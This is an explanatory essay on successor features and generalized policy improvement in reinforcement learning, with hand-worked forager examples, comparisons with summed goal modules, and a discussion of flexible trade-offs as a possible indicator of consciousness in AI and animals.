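# Successor features and generalized policy improvement: recombining learned goals in new situations

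## Competing goals, learned behaviour and the demand for flexible trade-offs

Successor features and generalized policy improvement are two techniques in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Together they let a system reuse learned behaviour when its goals change. Successor features record how much of each measured quantity (food, water, closeness to a target) a learned behaviour will collect, so when the importance of those quantities changes, the system can rescore the behaviour without further learning. Generalized policy improvement compares the scores of several stored behaviours and takes the action with the highest score under any of them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), working at DeepMind, introduced both under these names in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, though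 the formula behind successor features had appeared earlier under other names.

According to one checklist, an artificial system is more likely to be conscious if it responds flexibly to competing goals, as an animal does when it is both hungry and thirsty. An agent that uses these techniques to recombine what it learned about food and water to suit its present needs looks like a candidate, though how strong a candidate depends on how much of the situation is new to it.

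### A forager with two needs

Suppose a forager starts the day at its den, with a berry bush one step to the west and a pool two steps to the east, across a meadow. The day ends when the forager reaches the bush or the pool. In reinforcement learning, the den and the meadow are *states*, and going west or east is an *action*. The *dynamics* determine which state follows each action, with certainty in this example but in general only with some probability. Each step also gives a *reward*, which is a single number. The forager in this example is thirsty, so reaching the bush gives a reward of 1, reaching the pool gives 3, and every other step gives 0.

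Later rewards count for less. A *discount*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 the pool is worth 3 from the meadow and 2.7 from the den. The discounted total from some moment onward is the *return*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "always go west". The *action value* of a policy π, written Q^π(s, a), is the return the forager can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. With action values, we can compare the expected return from following the policy with the expected return from departing from it for one step.

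Richard Bellman turned the comparison into a method that computes the action values of the current policy, then forms a new policy that takes the highest-valued action in every state. His policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every starting point. This is because making one better choice and then following the old policy cannot do worse than following the old policy throughout, and the same holds when the forager makes the better choice again at each later step. Starting from "always go west", the thirsty forager needs two rounds of improvement.

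| State and action | Value under "always west" | Value after one improvement | Value after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Den, west | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Den, east | 0.81 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Meadow, west | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.43 |
| Meadow, east | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first column, going east is better only from the meadow. From the den it looks like a detour, because "always west" would turn the forager round as soon as it reached the meadow. So the first improvement changes only the action taken in the meadow. The second round evaluates the improved policy, under which a step east from the den leads on to the pool. After that, the policy already takes the best action in each state, and the process stops. A learning system usually has no map from which to compute these values, so it estimates them from experience, which takes far longer. The two alternating steps are the same.

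Suppose the forager has now drunk its fill and is hungry, so the bush gives a reward of 3 and the pool a reward of 1. The policy it worked out earlier still sends it east from the den for a return of 0.9, although a single step west would bring 3. Its stored values don't help it find the better route. The value 2.7 combines a fact about the world (water is two steps away) with a fact about the forager (water was worth 3 to it), and the forager can't separate the two from the number alone.

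### Several goals in one number

Barreto and colleagues separate them at the source, in the reward. They describe each step by a fixed list of measured quantities, the *features*, written φ, and they give each feature a *weight*, written w, for how much it counts at present. The reward is the weighted sum:

r = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

For the forager, the features are food and water. Arriving at the bush has features (1, 0), and arriving at the pool has features (0, 1). Thirst is the weight vector (1, 3), and hunger is (3, 1). Switching between thirst and hunger does not change the features or the map.

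The framework handles harms as easily as benefits, by giving them negative weights. If the bush has thorns, a third feature with a weight of −2 can represent them. The berries are then worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the hungry forager, against 0.9 for the distant pool, so it still goes west. If the weight on thorns drops below −2.1, it goes east. A trade-off in this framework is the point at which the better choice switches, and that point can move whenever a weight, a distance or an amount changes.

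Barreto and colleagues use hunger and thirst as an example. How desirable food or water is depends on the animal's state, and they suggest that one way to model this is to let the weights w represent "the taste of the agent at any given point in time". Their other example is a manufacturer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods fluctuate, so each new price list is a new w. They define a *task* as one choice of w, with the states, actions, dynamics, discount and features held fixed.

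Any reward can be written as φ·w, because a designer can make the reward itself one of the features. But once the features are fixed, the forager can only pursue goals that are weighted combinations of them. If it suddenly needs salt and no feature in φ measures salt, no setting of w will send it to a salt lick.

In an animal, the weights presumably depend on the condition of its body. In the framework, somebody supplies them, or the system estimates them by fitting observed rewards to features, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem. Successor features extend the separation of features and weights from single steps to whole courses of behaviour.

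### The agency indicator

The demand for flexible trade-offs comes from a different literature, on AI consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) surveyed neuroscientific theories of consciousness and drew from them fourteen "indicator properties" to look for in AI systems. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They claim only that systems with more of the properties are better candidates for consciousness. A later journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), likewise treats the indicators as informing one's credence about a particular system without settling whether it is conscious.

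The first of the two clauses in AE-1, the item on agency, is "Learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". Almost any reinforcement learner satisfies this clause, as Butlin and colleagues accept. Their conditions for agency are that a system's outputs affect its later inputs, that it pursues goals, and that it learns which outputs serve them. An image classifier fails the first condition because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. The forager meets all three conditions, and would do so even if berries had always been its only goal.

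The second clause, "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals", matters more. Butlin and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent's goals can be flexible. The agent may acquire new goals, as when an animal comes to value a sound that has regularly preceded food, or its existing goals may become more or less important as its needs change. They think the second kind of flexibility has a better-supported link to consciousness, and give two reasons.

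An agent that weighs hunger against thirst has to bring information about both together, so flexible trade-offs may require a centralised system that integrates value-relevant information from several sources. The agent must also compare different kinds of things. A litre of water and a handful of berries have no natural exchange rate, but a *common currency*, a single scale for all goals, would provide one. Some philosophers and scientists have suggested that in conscious creatures this scale is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience. If they are right, an agent that trades off its goals flexibly is doing something that conscious feeling does in us.

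Both reasons are hedged in the original, and the second is weaker for artificial agents than for animals. A reinforcement learner with a weighted-sum reward has its exchange rates written into w, so its design already includes a single scale. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes two kinds of common currency. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe them "as if" the agent were maximising some quantity, regardless of how it makes them. A mechanistic common currency is a stronger finding, because it is a scale inside the agent that actually produces the choices. Williams argues that even this would be a marker of pleasant and unpleasant states, not proof of them, because the brain seems to use several value signals that aren't tied to pleasure. A calm chess player, for example, can follow the shifting value of a position and feel very little.

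### Trade-offs in animals

The intuition behind AE-1 owes much to animal experiments in which researchers have used trade-offs as evidence of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Brown and Birch (2025) review this work in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* They call a trade-off *motivational* when the animal makes a flexible decision that takes conflicting motivations into account, and representing and balancing the options helps produce the behaviour. They exclude trade-offs that natural selection has already made. For example, some parasitoid wasps must decide when to stop laying eggs in one patch and look for another. They appear to follow a specialised rule, leaving with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met. On average, the rule comes close to the best compromise for the species in its usual environment, without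 the wasps having to weigh the options themselves.

Hermit crabs seem to do more. Robert Elwood and colleagues gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs were more likely to leave at once at higher voltages, but driving them out took a higher voltage if the shell was desirable or the water smelled of a predator. The voltage a crab tolerated rose with the value of what it stood to lose by leaving, much as the forager tolerates more thorns when it is hungrier.

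Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice between a rich sugar solution on an unpleasantly hot surface and a weaker one on a surface at room temperature. Most bees put up with the heat when the difference in sweetness was large, and almost none did when the solutions were equally sweet. The bees had to choose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied on memory or learned association. The pattern held in a follow-up with empty feeders, though that test used only ten bees.

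Researchers disagree about how much this shows about feeling. Brown and Birch concede that central processing of harmful stimuli is at best a necessary condition for pain, since the brain integrates much information unconsciously, as in early vision and posture control. Nobody seems to have established whether people can make trade-offs just as well without consciousness. And the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, passes a version of the test. It crosses a damaging barrier of copper or fructose more readily when the barrier is weak, when the smell of food beyond it is strong, or when it has not eaten for some hours. Brown and Birch answer that researchers should keep trade-offs as a marker but look harder at which ones an animal makes and by what mechanism. That seems right, and it makes the evidence depend on the details of a trade-off rather than its mere existence.

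*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models in a text game where the highest-scoring option also carried a stated amount of pain. When the pain was given on a numerical scale, three of the models, including GPT-4o, mostly took the points at low levels of pain and mostly gave them up above a threshold. Keeling and colleagues regard such trade-offs as inconclusive evidence of feeling even in animals, and as weaker evidence in language models, because the models differ from us in substrate and organisation and may be reproducing patterns in their training text.

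### Shifting circumstances and novel ones

AE-1 does not mention novelty. To explain its second clause, Butlin and colleagues give the example of an animal balancing several bodily drives, which they say requires prioritisation "sensitive to shifting circumstances". The forager's circumstances shift whenever it grows a little thirstier, though it may have met each mixture of hunger and thirst hundreds of times before. A system that had learned the right action for every mixture would satisfy the wording. Reading the clause to require that an agent's trade-offs also succeed in circumstances it has never met goes beyond the 2023 report.

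The closest thing to it in that report is a discussion of *unlimited associative learning*, an open-ended capacity to learn about novel stimuli and quickly revise the values attached to things. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed it as a sign that a lineage of animals has become conscious. Butlin and colleagues left it off their list of indicators. They argued that an artificial system might achieve it by very different means from animals, and that the proposal identifies a behavioural marker in living organisms, whereas the theories behind most of their indicators describe a mechanism. In any case, learning about something new is different from making a good trade-off when first encountering it.

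The wasps still provide a decent argument for the stricter reading. A fixed rule can imitate weighing very well in the environment that shaped it. Tests in familiar conditions will therefore not distinguish the rule from real weighing, though tests in conditions it was not tuned for might.

However, "novel" can mean several things. Michel Cabanac, a pioneer of this research, and his colleague Balasko had thirsty rats cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink, and varied both the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. Consumption rose so smoothly with each that the experimenters could predict how much a rat would drink at a combination they had not yet tried. Only the combination of warmth and sweetness was new. The hungry forager is in a similar position when its weights change to values it has never had, while the bush, the pool and the list of features stay the same.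 A need for salt or a flood across the meadow would be new in other ways. Success in one of these cases is little evidence of success in the others, so for each experiment on recombined behaviour we need to ask what was new to the agent and what its designers or earlier training had already fixed.

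## A two-goal forager worked through by hand

We can see how successor features and generalized policy improvement work by following a second forager on a map small enough to check every number by hand. Three corridors, each one cell long, lead from its starting point S to three places to feed. The left corridor, L, leads to A, a berry bush with 1 unit of food. The right corridor, R, leads to B, a pool with 1 unit of water. The middle corridor, M, leads to C, a patch of melons with 0.7 units of food and 0.7 of water. The forager can turn round in a corridor and return to S, but its day ends when it reaches A, B or C. The discount is again 0.9, and the first move is undiscounted.

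The forager has stored two policies. It learned the food seeker when only food mattered, with weights (1, 0), and the water seeker when only water mattered, with weights (0, 1). Now it is equally hungry and thirsty, with weights (0.5, 0.5), a mixture it has never had before. The berries and the pool are each worth 0.5 on arrival, and the melons are worth 0.7. The best plan from S is therefore to walk to C, where neither stored policy ever goes, for a return of 0.63.

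### From single rewards to whole behaviours

An action value Q^π(s, a) is an expected discounted total of rewards, and each reward is a weighted sum φ·w. If we put the second fact into the first, the weights come out as a common factor:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w

= ψ^π(s, a)·w

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of each step in turn, and E is the average over random outcomes. The part in brackets on the second line is the *successor features*, ψ^π(s, a), a list with one entry per feature. Each entry is the amount of that feature the forager can expect to collect, with later amounts discounted, if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on.

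When the food seeker goes left from S, it reaches the berries on its second move, so its successor features are (0.9, 0). Going left is therefore worth 0.9 under the old weights (1, 0) and 0.45 under the new weights (0.5, 0.5). The forager can compute the new value with two multiplications and an addition. Researchers call this rescoring *generalized policy evaluation*.

Taking w out of the brackets assumes that the weights stay the same throughout the predicted future. A real animal grows thirstier as it walks, and ψ·w doesn't account for that. This hardly matters here because the forager's days are so short.

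The forager still has to get ψ from somewhere. Barreto and colleagues show that it obeys an equation of the same form as the one Bellman used for action values, with features in the place of rewards:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

In this equation, φ stands for the features of the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and π(s′) is what the policy does there. With a map, we can calculate the values by working backwards from the places where the day ends. For the food seeker, the step from L to A has successor features (1, 0). The step from S to L collects nothing, so its successor features are 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). For a step back from M to S, they are 0.9 × (0.9, 0) = (0.81, 0).

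In M, the food seeker could get 0.7 units of food at once from the melons, but the berries three moves away are worth 0.81 after discounting, so it turns back. A step from S into M therefore has successor features 0.9 × (0.81, 0) = (0.729, 0). The water seeker turns back from M for the same reason. The next table gives the successor features of both policies, as (food, water), and their scores under equal needs.

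| Move | ψ, food seeker | ψ, water seeker | Score, food seeker | Score, water seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.729) | 0.45 | 0.3645 |
| S, middle | (0.729, 0) | (0, 0.729) | 0.3645 | 0.3645 |
| S, right | (0.729, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.3645 | 0.45 |
| L, on to A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L, back | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| M, on to C | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
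| M, back | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| R, on to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R, back | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.405 | 0.405 |

A learner without a map can estimate the same numbers from experience. After each move, it shifts its estimate of ψ a little towards the features just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Because the equation has Bellman's form, any method that learns action values can also learn successor features. This is no faster than ordinary learning and has to be done once for each stored policy, but it brings a benefit later, when the weights change.

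### Dayan's successor representation

Barreto and colleagues present successor features as an extension of the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. Dayan's idea was to describe each state by a prediction of how often the agent will visit every state from there on, under a fixed policy, with later visits discounted. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, write the prediction as

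M^π(s, s⁺) = E[1{s₀ = s⁺} + γ1{s₁ = s⁺} + γ²1{s₂ = s⁺} + …]

where 1{s₂ = s⁺} equals 1 if the agent is in state s⁺ after two moves and 0 if it is somewhere else. The value of a state is then the sum, over all states s⁺, of M^π(s, s⁺) times the reward at s⁺. As with successor features, the prediction depends on the policy and the dynamics, and the rewards come in only at the end. If the forager starts counting at its first arrival, to match the way it discounts rewards, the food seeker's predictions from S are 1 for L, 0.9 for A and 0 for every other place. Multiplied by the food at each place, they give 0.9, as before.

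Dayan's representation needs an entry for every state. The forager has only seven states, but the small maze game that Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used for their experiments in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* has about 10²⁸, because it has 76 cells, two ghosts and 75 places where there may or may not be a fruit. Successor features keep only the totals of a short list of quantities, so the forager needs two numbers however large its meadow is. They also work in continuous spaces, which have no separate states to count.

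The short list of features limits the goals the forager can pursue, as its need for salt showed. Dayan's representation has no such limit. Barreto and colleagues point out that his scheme is roughly what successor features become when the list has one yes-or-no feature for every possible transition. Each weight is then the reward for one transition, so the weights can express any reward function. With these features, a forager that had learned there was salt at the pool could put a weight on arriving at B and go there.

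Both schemes predict only what one policy would encounter, not everything in the environment. The food seeker's successor features for stepping from S into M don't include the melons, because the food seeker would turn back before reaching them. The next step of the method, which combines several policies, inherits this limitation.

### Improving on several policies at once

The forager could rescore its two policies, pick the better one and follow it all day. Under generalized policy improvement (GPI), it instead chooses afresh in every state, going by each action's highest score under any stored policy:

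π(s) = the action a that maximises max_i Q^π_i(s, a)

The index i runs over the stored policies, so the forager may choose one step using the food seeker's score and the next using the water seeker's.

It is not obvious that such switching is safe, since each score assumes that the forager will stick to one policy from then on. Barreto and colleagues proved that it is. Suppose that the forager's estimates of the action values are wrong by at most ε, for every state, action and stored policy. Then the GPI policy π satisfies

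Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^π_i(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

in every state and for every action. With exact scores, ε is 0, and the GPI policy does at least as well as the best of the stored policies from wherever the forager happens to be.

The proof is easiest to follow without errors. Write Q_max(s, a) for the highest score of action a under any stored policy. Suppose that the forager takes action a, arrives in s′, and there picks the action with the highest Q_max. Whatever stored policy i would have done in s′ was among the options, so the pick scores at least as high:

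r + γ max_b Q_max(s′, b) ≥ r + γQ^π_i(s′, π_i(s′))

The right-hand side, averaged over the possible s′, is Q^π_i(s, a). Since this holds for every stored policy, the left-hand side is on average at least Q_max(s, a). So the forager can make one GPI choice before collecting what the scores predict, and the total will not be lower. The same argument applies to each later choice. After k choices the total is still at least Q_max(s, a), and the predicted part is weighted by γᵏ. As k grows, this part approaches zero, leaving the return of the GPI policy.

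If the worst error anywhere in the store is ε, each round of the argument can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. Discounted and added up, these losses come to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), and switching from estimated to true scores can add another ε. The total, 2ε/(1 − γ), is also the bound on the loss from improving a single policy with inexact values. At a discount of 0.9 it is 20 times the worst error, and at 0.99 it is 200 times.

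Taking a maximum can also lead the forager to choose an action because the value estimate for one of its stored policies is too high. For this reason, one of the learning algorithms Barreto and colleagues tested keeps correcting whichever ψ produced the highest score.

### What equal needs bring out

Suppose the equally hungry and thirsty forager is in M. Going on to the melons scores 0.7 and going back scores 0.405, so it goes on, although both stored policies would have turned back. It has made a sensible compromise between two needs, with weights it has never had before, without further learning. Researchers call this *zero-shot* behaviour.

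The map and the features have not changed, and the forager has the entry (0.7, 0.7) for stepping from M to C because it tried that step, or a similar one, while exploring. One stored policy would have been enough for this choice, since both policies have the same entry for the melons. The second policy would matter at S if the weights were (0.2, 0.8). The best score in the food seeker's column would then be 0.18, for going left, while the water seeker's column would have 0.72 for going right.

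Under equal needs, though, the forager makes the wrong choice at S. Left and right score 0.45 each and the middle scores 0.3645, so the forager goes to the berries or the pool, depending on how it breaks the tie, and misses the melons, which are worth 0.63.

The two choices differ because GPI looks only one step past the stored policies. Each score is the value of taking one step and then following a stored policy for the rest of the day. From M, one step is enough to reach the melons. From S, the melons are two steps away, and under both stored policies the forager would turn round after the first. The step into M is worth 0.63 to a forager that uses GPI, because it would choose again on arriving in M and go on to the melons. The score of 0.3645 leaves out this second choice. The theorem still holds, because 0.63 is more than 0.3645, but it doesn't limit how far a score may fall below what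 the forager could get.

A further round of improvement would correct the mistake. The GPI policy's successor features for the step from S into M are (0.63, 0.63), which give that step a higher value than any other option at S. Barreto and colleagues note that once the GPI policy is added to the stored policies, the next round is ordinary policy improvement. But the forager has only just put this policy together and hasn't learned its successor features. Learning them takes experience, so the forager would no longer be acting zero-shot.

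The failure also depends on the discount used by the stored policies. With a discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the berries are worth only 0.25 to a food seeker in M, so it would take the melons instead. Both stored policies would then have successor features of (0.35, 0.35) for the step from S into M. That step would score 0.35, against 0.25 for left or right, so GPI would lead the forager from S to the melons. From S, the food seeker would still head for the berries and the water seeker for the pool. The success of recombination therefore depends partly on what the stored policies do in places they normally avoid, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of them as skills for reaching particular goals.

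Di Ventura and colleagues divide the possible shortfall of such methods into three parts, which come from searching too few policies, from rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features, and from errors in the learned ψ. The forager's rewards and successor features are exact, so its entire loss of 0.18 at S comes from searching too few policies. They write that such a loss is unavoidable unless the store contains an optimal policy for the new reward. That is too strong, because the case with a discount of 0.5 shows that the loss can be avoided without one, although nothing guarantees that it will be.

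### How many policies are enough

The forager can also avoid the mistake if it has already practised with equal needs and stored the policy it learned, which goes from S to the melons. The middle then scores 0.63 at S, and the forager takes it.

The third policy is useful even when the weights on food and water are unequal. Let f be the weight on food and 1 − f the weight on water. From S, the berries are worth 0.9f and the pool 0.9(1 − f). The melons are worth 0.63 for any f because they contain equal amounts of food and water. So the berries are best when f is above 0.7, the pool is best when f is below 0.3, and the melons are best in between. For any mixture of hunger and thirst, one of the three policies is optimal.

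Researchers call such a collection a *convex coverage set*. The term comes from work on problems with several objectives, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines it as a set that contains, for every choice of weights, a policy whose weighted total is as high as possible. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, showed that this older literature and the work on successor features address the same problem, with the objectives of the one in the role of the features of the other. In their version, a policy's successor features belong to the set if there are some weights w for which no other policy scores higher:

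CCS = {ψ^π : for some w, ψ^π·w ≥ ψ^π′·w for every policy π′}

In this formula, ψ^π is the policy's successor features averaged over the agent's possible starting states. The forager always starts from S, so the set is (0.9, 0), (0.63, 0.63) and (0, 0.9).

Alegre and colleagues proved that GPI over a convex coverage set is optimal for every choice of weights, without further experience of the environment. GPI over other sets can be suboptimal, as it was at S for the forager with two stored policies. They also give an algorithm for choosing which tasks to train on until the set is complete. For incomplete sets, Barreto and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, a limit on the loss that depends on how far the new weights are from the nearest ones the agent has trained on.

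Both results concern weighted sums, and maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose the melons were poorer and gave only 0.4 each of food and water. They would be worth 0.4 under any mixture, while the better of the berries and the pool is always worth at least 0.5. The forager would never choose the melons, whatever its weights, although they would still be the only place with both food and water. The melons would still be on the *Pareto frontier*, which means that no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in one, but they would no longer be in the convex coverage set. A forager that dies unless it gets a little of each would need to go to the melons, and it couldn't express this need by changing its weights.

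A complete store also changes what GPI contributes. With all three policies, the forager at S only has to choose the right one, because the store already contains the best behaviour for any mixture of needs, even when the weights are new. With two policies, the forager's step from M to the melons departed from both. An agent with a complete store performs better, but because it has already learned the best route, its success is weaker evidence that it can put together a new one.

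Larger stores also take longer to search. At each step, the forager has to score every action under every stored policy, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of policies. Di Ventura and colleagues propose reserving the strictest sense of "zero-shot" for methods whose computation doesn't grow this way. They place searches like GPI's in a grey area outside that sense, because these searches only choose among behaviours the agent has already encoded.

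### Adding up the scores of separate goal modules

Another way to handle competing goals is to give each goal its own learner and add up the learners' scores. Butlin and colleagues (2023) cite work on this design by Zack Dulberg and colleagues at Princeton. An early version of that work, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), used simulated agents with four bodily needs. Each need had an internal level that sank slowly, and the agent had to keep that level at a target. The agents moved about on a grid where each of four resources was concentrated around its own spot, and they could see only the cells next to them.

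Dulberg and colleagues compared two kinds of agent with about the same number of adjustable parameters. The first used one neural network, which learned action values from a single reward that measured how much each step reduced the combined shortfall in all four needs. The second used four smaller networks, or *modules*, each of which learned action values for one need. At every step, this agent added the four values for each action and took the action with the highest sum.

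The single network needed a carefully chosen initial period of random moves to find out where everything was. With almost no random moves, the modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module helps the others explore, because when the module for one need dominates, the agent visits places the other modules would not have led it to. The modular agent also reached its target levels sooner and overshot them less.

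Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value the agents had never encountered, although its target was 5. The modular agent kept the other three needs in balance, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. A longer follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same kinds of advantage in a variety of changing environments, and that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew.

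Part of the difference in the test with the fixed level may come from the reward formula. For the single network, Dulberg and colleagues raised each level's distance from its target to the fourth power, added the four results and took the square root. A level stuck 15 units from its target adds a constant of about 50,000 under that root. Correcting another need that is 1 unit off target then lowers the total by only about 0.002. If all the other needs, including the fixed one, had been on target, the same correction would have lowered it by 1. So the single network lost most of its incentive to look after the other three needs just as it met an unfamiliar input, and the test can't separate the two effects. The modules had separate rewards, so they didn't have this problem.

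Summed modules have a fault of their own. Suppose one module learns the best values for food, another learns the best values for water, and the forager takes the move with the highest sum. At L, the food module gives 1 to going on to the berries and 0.81 to going back. The water module gives 0 to going on and 0.81 to going back, because the pool is three moves away. The sums are 1 for going on and 1.62 for going back, so the forager returns to S. There, left and right score 1.629 each and the middle scores 1.458, so it enters a side corridor and turns back again, never eating or drinking. Even if it started in M, next to the melons, it would turn back, because going on scores 1.4 and going back scores 1.62.

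The mistake arises because each module's value is calculated as if that module will stay in control. The food module's 0.81 is correct if the forager heads for the berries after turning back, and the water module's 0.81 is correct if it heads for the pool. The sum counts both rewards, but the forager can get only one, since its day ends at the first place it reaches.

GPI also adds up food and water, since ψ·w is a sum over features, but it adds the amounts the forager would collect under the same policy and then picks the best policy. Summed modules find the best policy for each goal separately and then add the values. This difference in order makes the two methods err in opposite directions. With exact successor features, GPI's scores are never higher than what the forager will actually get. With exact values and no negative weights, the scores of summed modules are never lower than the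 best the forager could get, and they may be far higher.

The table shows what each design earns from S, with a discount of 0.9 and various weights on food.

| Weight on food | Best possible | GPI, two stored policies | GPI, three stored policies | Summed modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0 |

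The modular forager reaches the berries only when the weight on food is above 0.81, which leaves the other need with little influence. It fails when it has to weigh the two goals against each other.

Russell and Zimdars (2003) described this fault in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They studied an agent in which each subagent has its own reward and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest summed value. They found that the combined behaviour is optimal if the subagents learn by Sarsa but falls short of the optimum if they learn by Q-learning. Q-learning updates each subagent's values as if the next action will be the best one for that subagent's own reward, whereas Sarsa uses the action that the whole agent actually takes next.

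*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls the fault the "illusion of control". Its modules stand for ethical theories, and its agent faces a version of the trolley problem in which it can lie to a guard and then push a large man. When the modules learned by Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push the man, which made the lie pointless. It never did this when the modules learned by a variant of Sarsa. The forager that walks into L and turns round in front of the berries makes the same kind of mistake.

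Laroche and colleagues analysed the fault in general and called the resulting traps *attractors*. In their simplest example, an agent can stay put, take a reward r₁ for one module, or take a reward r₂ for another. Staying put has a summed value of γ(r₁ + r₂), because each module's value assumes that the agent will take that module's reward on the next move. If the rewards are equal and the discount factor γ is above 0.5, the agent stays put for ever.

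The agent looks like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it is exactly as hungry as it is thirsty. Laroche and colleagues point out that the donkey could escape by tossing a coin, but the modular agent assigns a strictly higher value to doing nothing than to pursuing either reward, so adding randomness to its choices doesn't fix the problem.

Modules with a lower discount factor γ are less likely to create attractors. Laroche and colleagues proved that there are none if every move is deterministic and can be undone, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, that limit is one third. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a γ of 0.5 is low enough for the forager. At S, the summed score is 0.7 for the middle and 0.625 for either side. At M, it is 1.4 for going on and 0.5 for going back, so the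 forager eats the melons.

Dulberg and colleagues' 2022 experiments also used a discount of 0.5, which they chose because the single network did best with it. Their grid differs from the forager's corridors in many ways, so we can't conclude that their modular agent would have got stuck at a discount of 0.9. But the fault was much less likely to appear at 0.5, so their favourable results don't show how summed modules behave when an agent has to plan further ahead.

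Low discounts cause other problems. In a maze game where an agent collects fruit and avoids ghosts, Laroche and colleagues found that modules of this kind got stuck when γ was high. When γ was low, they scored well but became very unstable once there was some noise. Modules that computed values as if future moves would be random didn't get stuck, but they made the agent too cautious to collect the fruit near the ghosts. Modules that evaluated the whole agent's actual policy, much as Sarsa does, gave the best results. They scored well and tolerated noise, but they have been proven to reach the optimum only when they receive the full state of the game.

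With this last remedy, the food and water modules both predict what the whole forager will collect under its actual policy, so their predictions are the two entries of ψ, the successor features, for that policy. For a forager that has learned with equal needs, both entries are 0.63 for the step from S into M, as in the third stored policy. They share the limitation of any single policy. If the weights change to (0.9, 0.1) and the forager only rescores this policy, it still goes to the melons for 0.63, when the berries would have brought it 0.81. To do better, it must either learn again or have kept the food seeker.

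## Four rooms and a robot arm: the first tests on unseen tasks

Barreto and colleagues tested successor features and GPI together in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent crosses a square floor plan of four rooms to reach a goal in the room farthest from its start. Twelve objects of three classes lie along the way, and the agent picks one up by passing over it. Each class has its own reward between −1 and 1, so some objects are worth a detour and others worth avoiding. Reaching the goal always gives a reward of 1, ends the episode and puts the objects back.

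Every 20,000 moves, the experimenters drew new rewards for the three classes at random, and each agent went through 250 such tasks in a row. An object could be attractive in one task and harmful in the next, but the rooms, the objects' positions and the goal stayed the same. Four yes-or-no features could express every task exactly. Three recorded whether the agent was over an object of a given class, and the fourth whether it had reached the goal.

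The tests compared three learners. The simplest used Q-learning and started from scratch whenever the task changed, which worked better than keeping its old values. The second used probabilistic policy reuse. It kept all its earlier policies and picked one for each episode, favouring those that had recently earned more, then followed it for some moves and its newest policy for the rest. The third used successor features. At the start of each task, it copied its latest successor features as a first guess for the new policy. It then estimated the new weights from the rewards it received and used GPI over all its stored policies.

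Over 30 runs, policy reuse earned on average about twice as much reward as Q-learning. The learner with successor features earned more than twice as much as policy reuse, and so at least roughly four times as much as Q-learning. Barreto and colleagues reported the best of 27 settings for policy reuse and the best of only 9 for their own method, so uneven tuning doesn't explain its lead.

The agent kept learning during the 20,000 moves of each task, so these returns show fast transfer and not purely zero-shot behaviour. It also had to learn what the objects were now worth, which it seems to have done quickly. In three tasks picked at random, it had a good estimate of the rewards after 200 moves, 1% of the total. Its stored successor features then gave it informative scores before it had learned much about the new task's own policy.

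To separate two sources of the advantage, Barreto and colleagues also tested the agent with GPI switched off. It still used successor features but acted only on the newest set. This version started out ahead of policy reuse but ended up earning at about the same rate. With GPI on, the agent stayed ahead throughout. The early lead came from separating features from weights, and the lasting gain came from choosing among many stored policies.

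### Learning the features from earlier tasks

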